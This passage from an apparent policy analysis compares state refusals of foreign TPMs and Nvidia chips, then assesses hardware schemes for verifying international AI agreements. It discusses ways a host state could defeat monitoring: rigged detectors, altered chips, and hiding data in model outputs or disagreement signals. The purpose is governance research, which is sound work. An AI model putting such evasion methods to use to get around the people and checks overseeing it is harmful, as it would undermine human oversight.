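The Congressional Research Service, which works for the US Congress, also suggests that China might use "purported security concerns" to make Nvidia disclose technology or offer more advanced chips. It gives no evidence of what Chinese officials intended. The timing gives the suggestion some support, since the summons came only days after US-Chinese trade talks in Stockholm (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). But the summons also came soon after H20 sales became possible again, which is when a regulator with a real security concern would have had to act.

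Chinese officials reportedly told companies to stop importing the H200, a better chip than the H20. This is some evidence that they had not complained about the H20 mainly to get a better chip. They may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but a simpler explanation is that they wanted to protect domestic chipmakers or avoid depending on a US supplier. A security concern could also explain the halt, though officials do not seem to have publicly raised one about the H200.

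Chinese buyers have shown much less fear of the hardware than their government has. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Someone who pays a smuggler for an Nvidia server evidently thinks its computing power is worth the risk of a hidden kill switch. An AI company that takes this risk would lose some computing power if the chips stopped, but a military or government office might lose a system it needed in a crisis.

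## What explains the refusals

China banned TPMs based on where they came from. Germany set conditions for how they should work, then largely accepted TPM 2.0 even though it met only some of them. In the dispute over Nvidia's AI chips, China again objected to a foreign supplier, but it acted through advice and reported import curbs rather than a published ban.

| | China and foreign TPMs, 2006–07 | Germany and TPM 2.0, 2013 | China and Nvidia, 2025–26 |
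|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the chip | Foreign companies, possibly including Germany's Infineon | Several companies, including Infineon | Nvidia, a US company |
| Who held its keys | The chip's maker certified them | The chip's maker, with Microsoft in a strong position over Secure Boot | Nvidia, for any built-in keys |
| Whose algorithms | International ones (RSA, SHA-1) | International ones, including US elliptic curves | Not part of the dispute |
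| Could the owner switch it off? | Yes, and it often arrived off | Only if the PC's maker allowed it | Unclear; China feared that others could |
| Domestic substitute | Three licensed TPMs | Infineon's TPMs, and Linux instead of Windows | AI chips from Huawei and others |
| What the state did | Banned foreign chips, later relaxed the ban | Set conditions, then certified and used TPMs | Summoned Nvidia, discouraged purchases, reportedly halted some imports |

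### Three possible motives

Fear of foreign intelligence, protection of domestic industry and insistence on owner control could each explain a refusal, but they predict different behaviour:

- A state that fears foreign spying should be strictest about its own government and military. It should also care what a component can do, and so worry more about a processor than about a TPM.
- A state that wants to protect its industry should refuse foreign products that domestic companies can replace, and tolerate the rest. Households matter as much as ministries, because they are customers too.
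- A state that insists on owner control should object to any chip its owner can't control, including a domestic one. It should drop the objection once the owner gets an off switch and control of the keys.

The demand for owner control explains the German objection well. The government made that demand regardless of the supplier's nationality, and long before the Snowden disclosures. But Germany later used TPM 2.0 even though the chip did not meet its conditions. The government probably did want owner control, but was not willing to give up Windows to get it. Germany also had its own TPM maker, which gave it an industrial reason to accept the technology.

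This explanation fails almost completely for China. China banned TPMs that owners could switch off, licensed domestic ones, and ordered its own institutions to use trusted computing. In 2015 it voted for TPM 2.0, which gives owners less control than the previous version did. The Chinese regulator's worry that Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely is about control, but the country's control rather than that of each computer's owner.

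### Spying or industry in China

It is harder to decide between the other two motives in China's case. There is good evidence that the government feared spying. The 1999 restrictions on the Pentium III applied to government computers, and the advice against Nvidia's H20 was reportedly strictest for government and national security work. WIK reports that where security requirements were high, the only operating system under consideration was Red Flag, a Chinese version of Linux. A government that feared spying had good reason to replace foreign operating systems in its most sensitive offices. The manufacturer Great Wall also tested over 50,000 of its first trusted computers in government and army offices.

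But the ban on foreign TPMs covered household laptops as well as sensitive offices, and there is no sign that anyone had first looked for a backdoor in the HP and Dell machines. The ban still affected ordinary users in 2021, when the South China Morning Post reported that many people in China were struggling to install Windows 11 on PCs without TPMs. Protecting household laptops from foreign intelligence would hardly justify these difficulties.

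The industrial motive was also fairly open. According to WIK, people in China feared that trusted computing might push Chinese companies out of world markets, and the companies asked for protection from foreign competitors whenever the subject came up. The government hoped that equipping all its offices with the technology by 2010 would make its suppliers more competitive abroad.

China imposed similar requirements in other markets. ECIPE lists an unpublished requirement from 2009 that all wireless equipment support WAPI, a Chinese security standard for Wi-Fi, even though an international standard existed. In early 2012, officials informally announced that 4G networks using the Chinese-backed TD-LTE technology could use only domestic encryption algorithms. ECIPE's database collects trade barriers, so it covers the effects on foreign companies more than China's security reasons. Still, a government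 worried only about spies would have less reason to keep such a requirement unpublished.

China's research priorities, as WIK describes them, help distinguish between the two motives. A processor has access to far more than a separate TPM does, so a government that ranked components by danger would have started with the processor. But China gave lower priority to processors and chipsets, where its companies lagged furthest behind. It concentrated on parts where they were making progress, such as firmware and operating systems, and on making its own TPMs.

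Suppose a ministry replaced the foreign TPM in a PC with a Chinese one but kept the Intel processor. The TPM's foreign maker could no longer copy the disk key. But a malicious processor could still read the key as soon as the Chinese TPM released it. The replacement would therefore make the ministry only a little more secure, but it would give Chinese chip companies a market.

This is evidence against fear being the only motive, but it is weaker than it might seem. A frightened government can't install a processor that nobody in the country can make, so it would be sensible to work on the easier parts first, even if the processor was the bigger danger.

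The restrictions on Nvidia's chips fit the same pattern. In 2007 China had no good substitute for foreign processors and kept buying them. By 2025 Huawei and others were selling AI chips, and China began to discourage purchases from Nvidia. The availability of a substitute seems to strongly influence when China refuses a foreign component, and fear of foreign intelligence seems to strongly influence where it is strictest. The current encryption rules also fit this, since they are strictest for critical infrastructure.

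This explanation is tentative because there are only three disputes, two of them with the same government. In nearly all the Chinese decisions, security and industrial policy also favored the same choice. A case would be more informative if China had refused a foreign component it could not replace, or welcomed one that competed directly with a strong Chinese product.

Most of the deliberations were also secret. Germany's are known partly from a leak. In China, WIK found that the ministries kept quiet about their influence on the China Trusted Computing Group, while the group kept insisting that its motives were purely industrial. Yet in an interview its own deputy director, Yanwen Qu, made clear that national security gave the government a strong incentive to intervene in the standards. WIK expected that intervention to cause trouble in international trade, so the group had a reason to play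 it down. (This is the reverse of the usual suspicion, in which a government presents protectionism as security.)

### The United States required TPMs

In March 2006, a month before Chinese officials objected to Dell's TPMs, the US Army bought Dell and Gateway laptops with TPM 1.2. The Army was about to require the chip in all its computers, as Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported that July.

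The whole Defense Department followed on 3 July 2007, about three months after China published the last of its rules against foreign TPMs. *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) required new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers to include a TPM of version 1.2 or higher wherever one was available. An office that bought a computer without a TPM when one was available had to justify this in writing. The memorandum did not restrict where the chip came from.

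The Department of Defense was in effect buying TPMs before it had much use for them. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) gives practical reasons: many future programs would use the TPM, some of the armed services already required it, and most new computers had one anyway. The department didn't ask anyone to add TPMs to old machines.

A 2014 instruction continues the requirement. The NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) explains that a TPM inside the processor satisfies it, but one implemented only in software does not. The NSA also recommends using the computer maker's certificates, which can refer to the TPM's own certificate, to check whether someone tampered with a machine during production or transport. If the US military followed this recommendation, it would rely on manufacturers' certificates, as every other relying party does.

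This requirement does little to separate the three motives, because American companies dominated the TCG and the United States had little reason to refuse their chips. It is more informative about the German fear that TPM 2.0 was a tool of the NSA. It is evidence against a simple backdoor, because a foreign intelligence service might have found one and used it against the Pentagon's own computers. The NSA could still have wanted a weakness that only it could exploit, and the requirement is much weaker evidence against that.

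### The United States barred Chinese equipment

When the supplier is Chinese, US policy looks a lot more like China's. The main rule is Section 889 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), the contract clause that implements it, has two parts:

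- Since 13 August 2019, federal agencies may not buy systems that use covered Chinese equipment as a substantial or essential component, or as critical technology.
- Since 13 August 2020, they may not make contracts with companies that use such systems, even if the use has nothing to do with the contract.

The rule covers all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when it is used for national security, such as guarding government buildings. The Secretary of Defense can add companies with links to the Chinese government. A software company that relies on Huawei equipment for its office network could lose its federal contracts, even if no government data passes through that network.

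Telecommunications equipment is exempt if it can neither redirect users' traffic nor read their data. If the refusals stem from fear of spying, we would expect an exemption like this, which depends on what the equipment can do. The Chinese regulator was less accommodating in 2006, when HP and Dell argued that a TPM could only identify users.

A newer US rule, Section 5949 of the act for fiscal year 2023, will bar agencies from buying electronics that contain certain semiconductors, including chips from the Chinese companies SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The ban starts on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, proposed the details in February 2026 in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). The council justifies the ban on the grounds that production offers many opportunities to insert hardware backdoors and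 malicious firmware, and that such risks become much harder to find once the chip is inside a product.

Sellers would make a "reasonable inquiry" into where the chips came from and certify the result, without having to test them. The US government would judge chips by who made them instead of inspecting them, much as China did with TPMs. It also makes allowances where it lacks replacements. Agencies can keep the equipment they have, and commercial products with no alternative source are exempt for another year. China made similar allowances for foreign processors.

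Neither rule currently seems to cover the Chinese-designed NS350 TPM. Its maker, Nationz, is not one of the named companies, and the silicon comes from Taiwan. But officials could add Nationz if they decided it was connected to the Chinese government.

So a state can refuse hardware because of its origin without having China's political system or industrial plans. The US and China differ more in whom their rules bind. These US rules apply to federal agencies and their contractors, while China's 2007 rules applied to every Chinese company and citizen.

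### Russia and its neighbours

Russia is also said to refuse TPMs. In Verdict's *Windows 11 broken in China due to security chip requirement*, William Li, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said Microsoft's exception to the Windows 11 TPM requirement was for countries that "don't allow original encryption technologies, namely China and Russia".

The Russian rules are looser than that. Laptops, phones and routers with encryption can enter the Eurasian Economic Union (Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan) once someone has registered a notification describing their cryptographic functions, according to IFCG's *Importation of cryptographic devices. Notifications*. WTO's *Russian Federation #3649 (v.1)*, an entry in a database of trade restrictions, includes computer parts with encryption functions, so a TPM sold on its own would probably need a notification too.

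In Russia, importers normally have to notify a centre of the Federal Security Service and get its authorization. Digital Policy Alert reports that in 2022 the government introduced a simpler procedure, later extended through 2024, that also lets certain industry associations grant permits. The change was presumably a response to sanctions, which had made foreign electronics harder to get. If so, Russia relaxed its controls when it most needed imports, which fits the idea that the lack of a substitute matters more than fear.

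In Belarus, a 1997 resolution bans imports and exports of cryptography without a licence, according to the University of Massachusetts' *Countries with Encryption Restrictions* (2025). These restrictions are all permit systems for encryption in general. Russia and Belarus seem to have no official ban on foreign TPMs, and China may be the only country that has ever had one.

### The origin of the US elliptic curves

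Evidence about the products rarely settled these disputes. Nvidia's denial did not prevent the restrictions on its chips. China relaxed its import controls through a general law on encryption, although nobody had shown that foreign TPMs were trustworthy. The BSI's certificates may have reassured the German authorities, who also had little choice because Windows 11 requires a TPM.

Evidence has worked much better for algorithms. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. One of them, P-256, is among the curves that TPM 2.0 chips use to sign reports. Each curve depends on a coefficient, b, derived by hashing a 20-byte number called a seed. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining where it got them.

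The hash kept the NSA from choosing b directly, but the agency could have tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew. People had reason to be suspicious, because the NSA did put a backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. The best available explanation of the seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made them from a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the exact words, but nobody managed to reproduce the seeds.

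In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) solved the puzzle. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, wrote his own program and got the same seeds. For P-256, the process in Valsorda (2026), *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, went like this:

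1. The NSA's program started drand48 with the time, 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
2. It took 20 bytes of output as a candidate seed.
3. It calculated the curve for that seed and rejected it if the curve failed certain tests.
4. It repeated this with the next 20 bytes. The 1,842nd candidate gave P-256.

The 876th candidate also passed all the known tests, but the NSA didn't publish it, for reasons that remain unexplained. Across all the curves Valsorda checked, about half of the valid seeds are missing in this way. An old bug might be responsible.

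Even so, the NSA had little room to cheat. Valsorda generously assumes that it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable candidates:

63,072,000 seconds × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2^30 choices

In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to exploit about 2^70 choices of seed. If a weak curve occurred only once in 2^70 tries, someone with 2^30 tries would have about one chance in a trillion of finding it. A much more common weakness is possible in principle, but Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to know of one that nobody else had found in 15 years. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over Curve25519, a rival design by Bernstein.

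The result is convincing because nobody has to trust the NSA or Anthropic. The seeds are public and the same for everyone, and anyone can run the calculation. A wrong explanation would have almost no chance of producing the right 20 bytes.

A TPM is much harder to clear of suspicion than the NIST curves. Its firmware is normally hidden and may change with an update, so checking one chip reveals little about another. The seed behind its endorsement key has to stay secret, so the manufacturer can't publish it for others to check. Predictability cleared the NIST curves, but it would make a TPM's keys insecure. If a TPM made its private keys with drand48 and the time, anyone who could guess the time could recalculate the keys. The chip could have this flaw even if it used a sound P-256 curve.

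The closest equivalent for chips is the ROCA flaw, which researchers discovered from public keys alone, but a chip that passes such a test may still have something else hidden in it.

The explanation of the seeds also came very late. By October 2026, China's own elliptic-curve algorithm had been public for almost sixteen years, and Chinese rules already favoured it in the most sensitive systems.

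## Which roots of trust rival states could accept for AI verification

A government that buys a PC has to trust the TPM only for its own purposes. An agreement on AI is harder because two rival states would depend on the same device and fear different things from it. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and each checks the other's data centres. Each state would be the host (the "prover" in technical papers) for the data centres it runs, and the relying party (the "verifier") when it reads reports from the other's. The host would fear that the checking device will leak its models, code and customers' data, while the relying party would fear that the device will produce false reports to help the host.

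China dealt with foreign TPMs by replacing them with domestic ones. If it did the same for AI verification and monitored its AI chips with a Chinese root of trust, it could be fairly confident that nothing leaked. But the United States would learn almost nothing from the reports, because the Chinese government could have told the manufacturer to let the device sign false ones. An American root of trust would reassure the United States, but China would worry about leaks.

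The cheapest option would be to use security functions that many processors already have. With "confidential computing", a chip runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot see into, and signs a report that identifies the program. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) applies this to confidential audits of AI models. Each participant checks the signed report, so nobody has to rely on another participant's verdict, but they all have to trust the chip maker's certificates, as with a TPM.

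The security functions in current AI chips may also be too weak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that lone researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security hardware, including an Intel TPM in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after production, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

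### A second processor beside the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would move the checking to a separate processor built for the purpose. In the design that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose, it works roughly like this:

1. The AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" share a tamper-proof enclosure.
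2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt and sign it.
3. The guarantee processors of many chips combine their records into one signed statement, for example that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train. The exact amount stays secret.
4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the keys. It can also blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip.

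A guarantee processor has direct access to the AI chip's data, while a TPM has only what the firmware sends it. A host would therefore find the guarantee processor harder to deceive, but the processor could also leak much more.

The guarantee processor could also block work that breaks a set of rules. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They also suggest that the processor might have to install an update about every three months or else stop the AI chip. To a Chinese regulator, this would look much like the remote shutdown it feared in Nvidia's chips. China could demand a veto over updates. But if every state had a veto, any of them could stop everyone's chips by blocking a required update, unless the old version could stay in force during a disagreement.

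To make the device acceptable to all sides, Petrie and colleagues want a fully open design and a supply chain that every party can monitor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider three ways to get there:

- **Adapt an existing security chip after an international review.** They expect most commercial designs to fall short, because manufacturers hurry and plan for weaker attackers.
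- **Design a new one together.** Each side would have to justify its design choices, which makes it harder to slip in a weakness.
- **Use two guarantee processors, one from each bloc.** The device locks if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie give the extra cost as perhaps 10% of the AI chip's price instead of 5%.

Even the third option needs both blocs to trust one part, the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

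An open design also doesn't show that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore station observers from each bloc in the factories, lock the machines to the agreed design and send the chips to randomly chosen test laboratories. Inspectors would also examine about one finished device in 1,000 very closely. If a saboteur has altered n devices and the examination always recognises an altered one, the chance of catching at least one is:

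1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

This comes to 99% for 5,000 altered devices, 63% for 1,000 and only 1% for 10. The sampling therefore protects the relying party fairly well, since a host would need many altered devices to train a large model in secret, but it protects secrets badly, because a single altered device might be enough to leak a model. Allocating devices to customers at random helps a little, because the saboteur cannot choose which customer gets the altered one.

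The examination may also miss flaws. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Researchers have hidden a flaw by changing only the impurities added to the silicon, without adding circuitry or changing the layout. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available countermeasures and finds that none is sufficient alone. It proposes that neutral authorities carry out stricter checks on the most critical chips.

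A guarantee processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, which would make it easier to examine. Harack and colleagues say rivals could jointly produce simple verification chips in older factories, which have fewer trade secrets to protect. But governments have no finished design to adopt yet. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford expected to release its first design profile in late 2026.

### A data centre both sides trust

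Another approach leaves the AI chips unchanged. The host records what its chips did, and a verification facility re-runs random samples of that work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include this among their methods for ruling out large training runs, but call the mutually trusted computers it needs "a tall order".

In the version by Harack and colleagues, the parties build, maintain and guard the facility together, and neither can see the data inside. A check would go as follows:

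1. While the host's chips work, the relying party receives a hash of each piece of work but not the work itself.
2. Later, the relying party picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The host delivers the matching data to the facility, which hashes the data again to make sure that the host has not changed anything.
4. The facility re-runs the work, tests whether it broke the rules and releases only the verdict.

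The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a host misreports one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

Either the AI chips' confidential computing functions or separate network equipment can produce the hashes in step 1. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that the two sets of hashes come from different roots of trust. They concede that a state with strong cyber capabilities might break the chip-based method and that the network-based method still needs a lot of development.

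Building the facility jointly does not settle who makes its processors. Baker and colleagues offer a practical answer in which the relying party, worried about false reports, supplies, secures and operates the machines. The host, worried about leaks, supervises their use, limits what they can send out, checks staff as they leave, and may have to build a metal cage around the room to block radio signals.

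The arrangement has a gap when the relying party wants to re-run work on the same type of AI chip as the host used, since that chip may come from the host's own industry. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gets around this by using a small device that the relying party trusts. The device gives the AI chip the inputs but not the result that the host reported, so a compromised chip cannot simply copy that result. The chip returns its own result, and the device compares the two.

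### Checks outside the AI chip

Baker and colleagues would combine six layers of verification, so that a cheater has to defeat all of them:

- security functions inside the AI chips
- devices that copy network traffic between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need no hardware root of trust. They could start soon, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The network devices and sensors can come from suppliers that the relying party trusts, and both sides can examine them before use. Baker and colleagues admit that states may need millions of these devices and that outside measurements leave room for error. A host could probably hide a small share of its computing from them. Baker and colleagues also expect the technical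 layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. It would place a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A processor that the relying party trusts hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes. An optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two, gives the host a copy of what is sent. The host calculates the same hashes and compares them with this copy to confirm that the relying party received nothing else.

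The relying party's processor could still leak secrets by varying the timing of the hashes, so the hashes also pass through a device belonging to the host that forwards them at regular intervals. Because the host could use this device to alter the hashes, a second splitter lets the relying party's processor compare the device's output with what it sent.

The host could also hide messages in unused or random parts of the ordinary traffic. To prevent this, the device overwrites them with random numbers that neither the host nor the relying party can choose alone. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the host contributes 0110 and the relying party 1011, the result is 1101. As long as one side chooses randomly, the other can't control the result.

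Both sides still have to trust the splitters, but a piece of glass is much easier to inspect than a processor. The rest of the design has large gaps. Nobody has yet tested the complete device, and it works only if guards and sensors ensure that data can't leave the building another way. A host could also hide information in small variations in its AI models' answers, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). In the worst case, with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The facility could detect these variations if the host made its calculations exactly repeatable.

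In the working paper, Cankaya concludes that researchers should largely give up on processors that two rival states can both trust, and that a relying party should distrust any foreign-made processor, even after an inspection. The flexHEG designers are more hopeful about joint design and supervised production. The disputes over TPMs and Nvidia's chips mostly support Cankaya, since neither China nor the United States has treated inspection as enough to trust a chip from a suspect manufacturer. But neither has had the chance to help design a rival's chip and watch its production, so the flexHEG designers could still be right.

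### Why two roots help one side more than the other

Several of these designs require two roots of trust to agree, one from each side. In an example with invented numbers, an inspector thinks there is a 2% chance that the host has subverted the inspector's root and a 50% chance that the host's own root is dishonest. If the host has broken the rules, the inspector gets a false pass only when both roots fail, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% if the failures are independent. With only its own root, the inspector would face a 2% chance of a false pass.

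For leaks, the host uses the same estimates, a 2% chance that its own root is bad and a 50% chance that the inspector's is. One bad root is enough for a leak, so the probability is 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 51%. The host can reduce this by controlling what leaves the room. If its controls miss one leak in 20, the remaining risk is 51% × 0.05, or about 2.6%.

| Roots in the room | Inspector's risk of a false pass | Host's risk of a leak |
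|---|---|---|
| Host's only | 50% | 2% |
| Inspector's only | 2% | 50% |
| Both | 1% | 51% |
| Both, and the host controls the exits | 1% | 2.6% |

Adding the host's root to the inspector's own lowers the inspector's risk only from 2% to 1%. Letting in the inspector's root raises the host's risk from 2% to 51%, but controlling the exits brings it back almost to 2%. The rules about the room may therefore matter more in a negotiation than the number of roots.

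The 1% also depends on the two roots sharing no important components. Suppose half of the inspector's 2% comes from a component in both roots, where one flaw would defeat both. The risk of a false pass is then 1% + 1% × 0.5 = 1.5%. If all of the 2% comes from shared components, the second root adds no protection. Two roots could easily share a component, since one faulty Infineon library ended up in TPMs and identity cards from several brands. Cankaya therefore wants the computers in a verification facility to come from separate supply chains and share as little code as possible.

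Cankaya would use at least three computers, one that the host trusts, one that the relying party trusts and one from a third party. All receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree. The host then retransmits the verdict with its own equipment to remove any hidden signal.

Even so, a dishonest computer can leak one bit each time it disagrees on purpose, because everyone outside can see that there was no verdict. 256 deliberate disagreements could reveal an encryption key. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many disagreements to tolerate before investigating.

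They could not set the limit at zero, because computers also make accidental errors. If each of the three computers makes one error in 10,000 checks, a round of 3,200 checks will produce about one false alarm. Someone then has to decide whether the error was accidental, which is partly a political question.

### What nuclear inspectors did

Nuclear arms control has faced the same conflict for decades. A radiation detector that can confirm an object is a warhead also collects data about the warhead's design. The host fears that the inspector will take this data home, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the detector.

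One answer was to design the equipment jointly and limit what it reveals. Cankaya gives two examples, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. It analyses the detector's data and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed. TRIS uses custom hardware that performs a single comparison on a simplified radiation spectrum.

Even when both sides design a device together, the inspector can't be sure that the one in the room matches the design. Arms control specialists address this by selecting units at random and examining some of them later. For example, the host might build 20 identical detectors, from which the inspector picks one to use and five to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the used detector because it may have recorded secrets.

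If the host rigs only one detector, the inspector has a 5% chance of using it. Rigging more detectors raises the chance that the inspector uses a rigged one, but also the chance that one ends up in the inspector's laboratory. The host does best by rigging three, which gives it an 8% chance of getting away with a false reading and the inspector a 60% chance of finding a rigged detector. These numbers assume that the laboratory recognises every rigged detector it examines.

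Baker and colleagues note that inspectors are themselves a security risk, so hosts have had their own people accompany them at all times. Harack and colleagues credit the success of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly to hardware that could check missiles as they left a Soviet plant. That hardware took a long time to develop, and work on it had begun years before the treaty.

This record is less encouraging for complicated electronics. According to Cankaya, three decades of research have not produced an electronic system that both sides trust, except for extremely simple chips. A warhead detector needs only a few calculations, while a facility that re-runs AI work needs some of the most complex chips in existence. Random selection therefore suits splitters and small comparison devices much better than AI chips. Cankaya wants the optical parts to be easy to swap, so that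 either side could send one to a laboratory at short notice.

The International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of the states it inspects, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects a similar agency for AI to have the same limits. A state that distrusts a device could therefore refuse to let it in, much as China refused foreign TPMs.

### Five predictions

Most research on AI verification is about whether the technology could work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. The TPM and Nvidia disputes are mostly about those problems, so they allow some predictions. These predictions assume that the United States and China reach an agreement on AI that includes technical verification. The percentages are rough judgements based on a handful of cases.

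1. **Neither state will rely on a processor that the other side made and certified unless something independent checks it (90%).** China barred foreign TPMs without anyone having found a fault in them, and US purchasing rules also judge equipment by its maker. Nvidia's assurances did not end the restrictions on its chips. The prediction is wrong if either state accepts reports from the rival's chips because of a certificate or a published design alone.

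2. **The two sides will agree on algorithms fairly easily, and argue much longer about who makes the devices and certifies their keys (80%).** TPM 2.0 made room for China's algorithms, and China voted for it as an international standard, but kept the right to decide which chips its most sensitive systems may use. Talks that settle the manufacturers and certificates and then fail over a hash function would refute this.

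3. **The first agreement will exempt military data centres or give them separate rules (85%).** China's advice against the H20 was reportedly strictest for government and security work, and the US ban on Huawei equipment began with federal agencies. Both states would be asking their armed forces to accept a device that they discourage or forbid in much less sensitive offices. If the first agreement puts the same devices into military and commercial data centres on the same terms, the prediction fails.

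4. **Both states will accept devices that report on AI chips before they accept devices that can stop them (75%).** The Chinese regulator objected to tracking as well as remote shutdown, so it would not welcome reporting either. But a false report does limited damage, while a shutdown in a crisis could disable a whole data centre. Even the US House's amendment on chip security avoided requiring a kill switch. The counterexample would be an agreement whose first devices stop a chip unless the rival renews its permission.

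5. **Most countries outside the two blocs will join without insisting on a root of trust of their own (65%).** Germany set conditions for TPM 2.0 and then used it without getting most of them, because it wanted to keep Windows. Aarne and Petrie add a better reason. If a device contains one processor from each bloc and both must agree, other countries can trust it as long as the two blocs do not conspire against them. The prediction is the least certain of the five, because Germany had Infineon and many countries have no comparable company. It fails if several large countries, such as India and Brazil, stay out mainly because they have no root of their own.

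### What reciprocity could change

The best argument against using the TPM disputes as a guide is that a treaty would be reciprocal. A Chinese ministry that accepted an American TPM got a slightly more secure PC, but the United States did not have to accept a Chinese chip in return. Under a treaty, China would let foreign devices into its data centres and could put its own in American ones. A state that refused the devices would also lose its best way of seeing what its rival was doing.

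A treaty could give states a much stronger reason to accept verification than PC buyers had to accept TPMs. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lets countries keep using AI chips as long as others can verify what the chips do, and requires chips that can't be verified well enough to stay switched off. China could ban foreign TPMs and still buy computers, but under this draft a state that rejected every form of verification would lose the use of its AI chips.

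Reciprocity also discourages cheating. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, under which a state that wants to keep its cheating secret will not cheat if the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. If a state would gain 10 from cheating and lose 100 if caught, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it, so the devices don't have to be perfect. This works better against false reports than against leaks. If a state is caught training a forbidden model, the other side can end its own restraint, but no response can undo the theft of a model.

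A second difference is the size of the market. China probably refused foreign TPMs partly to protect its own chipmakers, and a few thousand splitters and sealed computers would hardly be a market worth protecting. If that motive was strong, China may be easier to persuade in treaty negotiations than its record suggests. This doesn't help proposals to put the root of trust inside AI chips, though, because the market for those is enormous.

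Such proposals would also be less reciprocal than they look. If verification relied on functions in AI chips, and many data centres in both countries used Nvidia chips, an American company would vouch for both sides. Devices outside the AI chip avoid this because each state can supply its own.

Reciprocity therefore weakens the fourth prediction more than the first. China might accept a device that can stop its chips if it had the same power over American ones, which is a good reason not to put the fourth prediction above 75%. The first is much safer, because even a state that badly wanted a treaty could ask for its own root of trust alongside its rival's, and the extra root would probably cost little compared with the AI chips.
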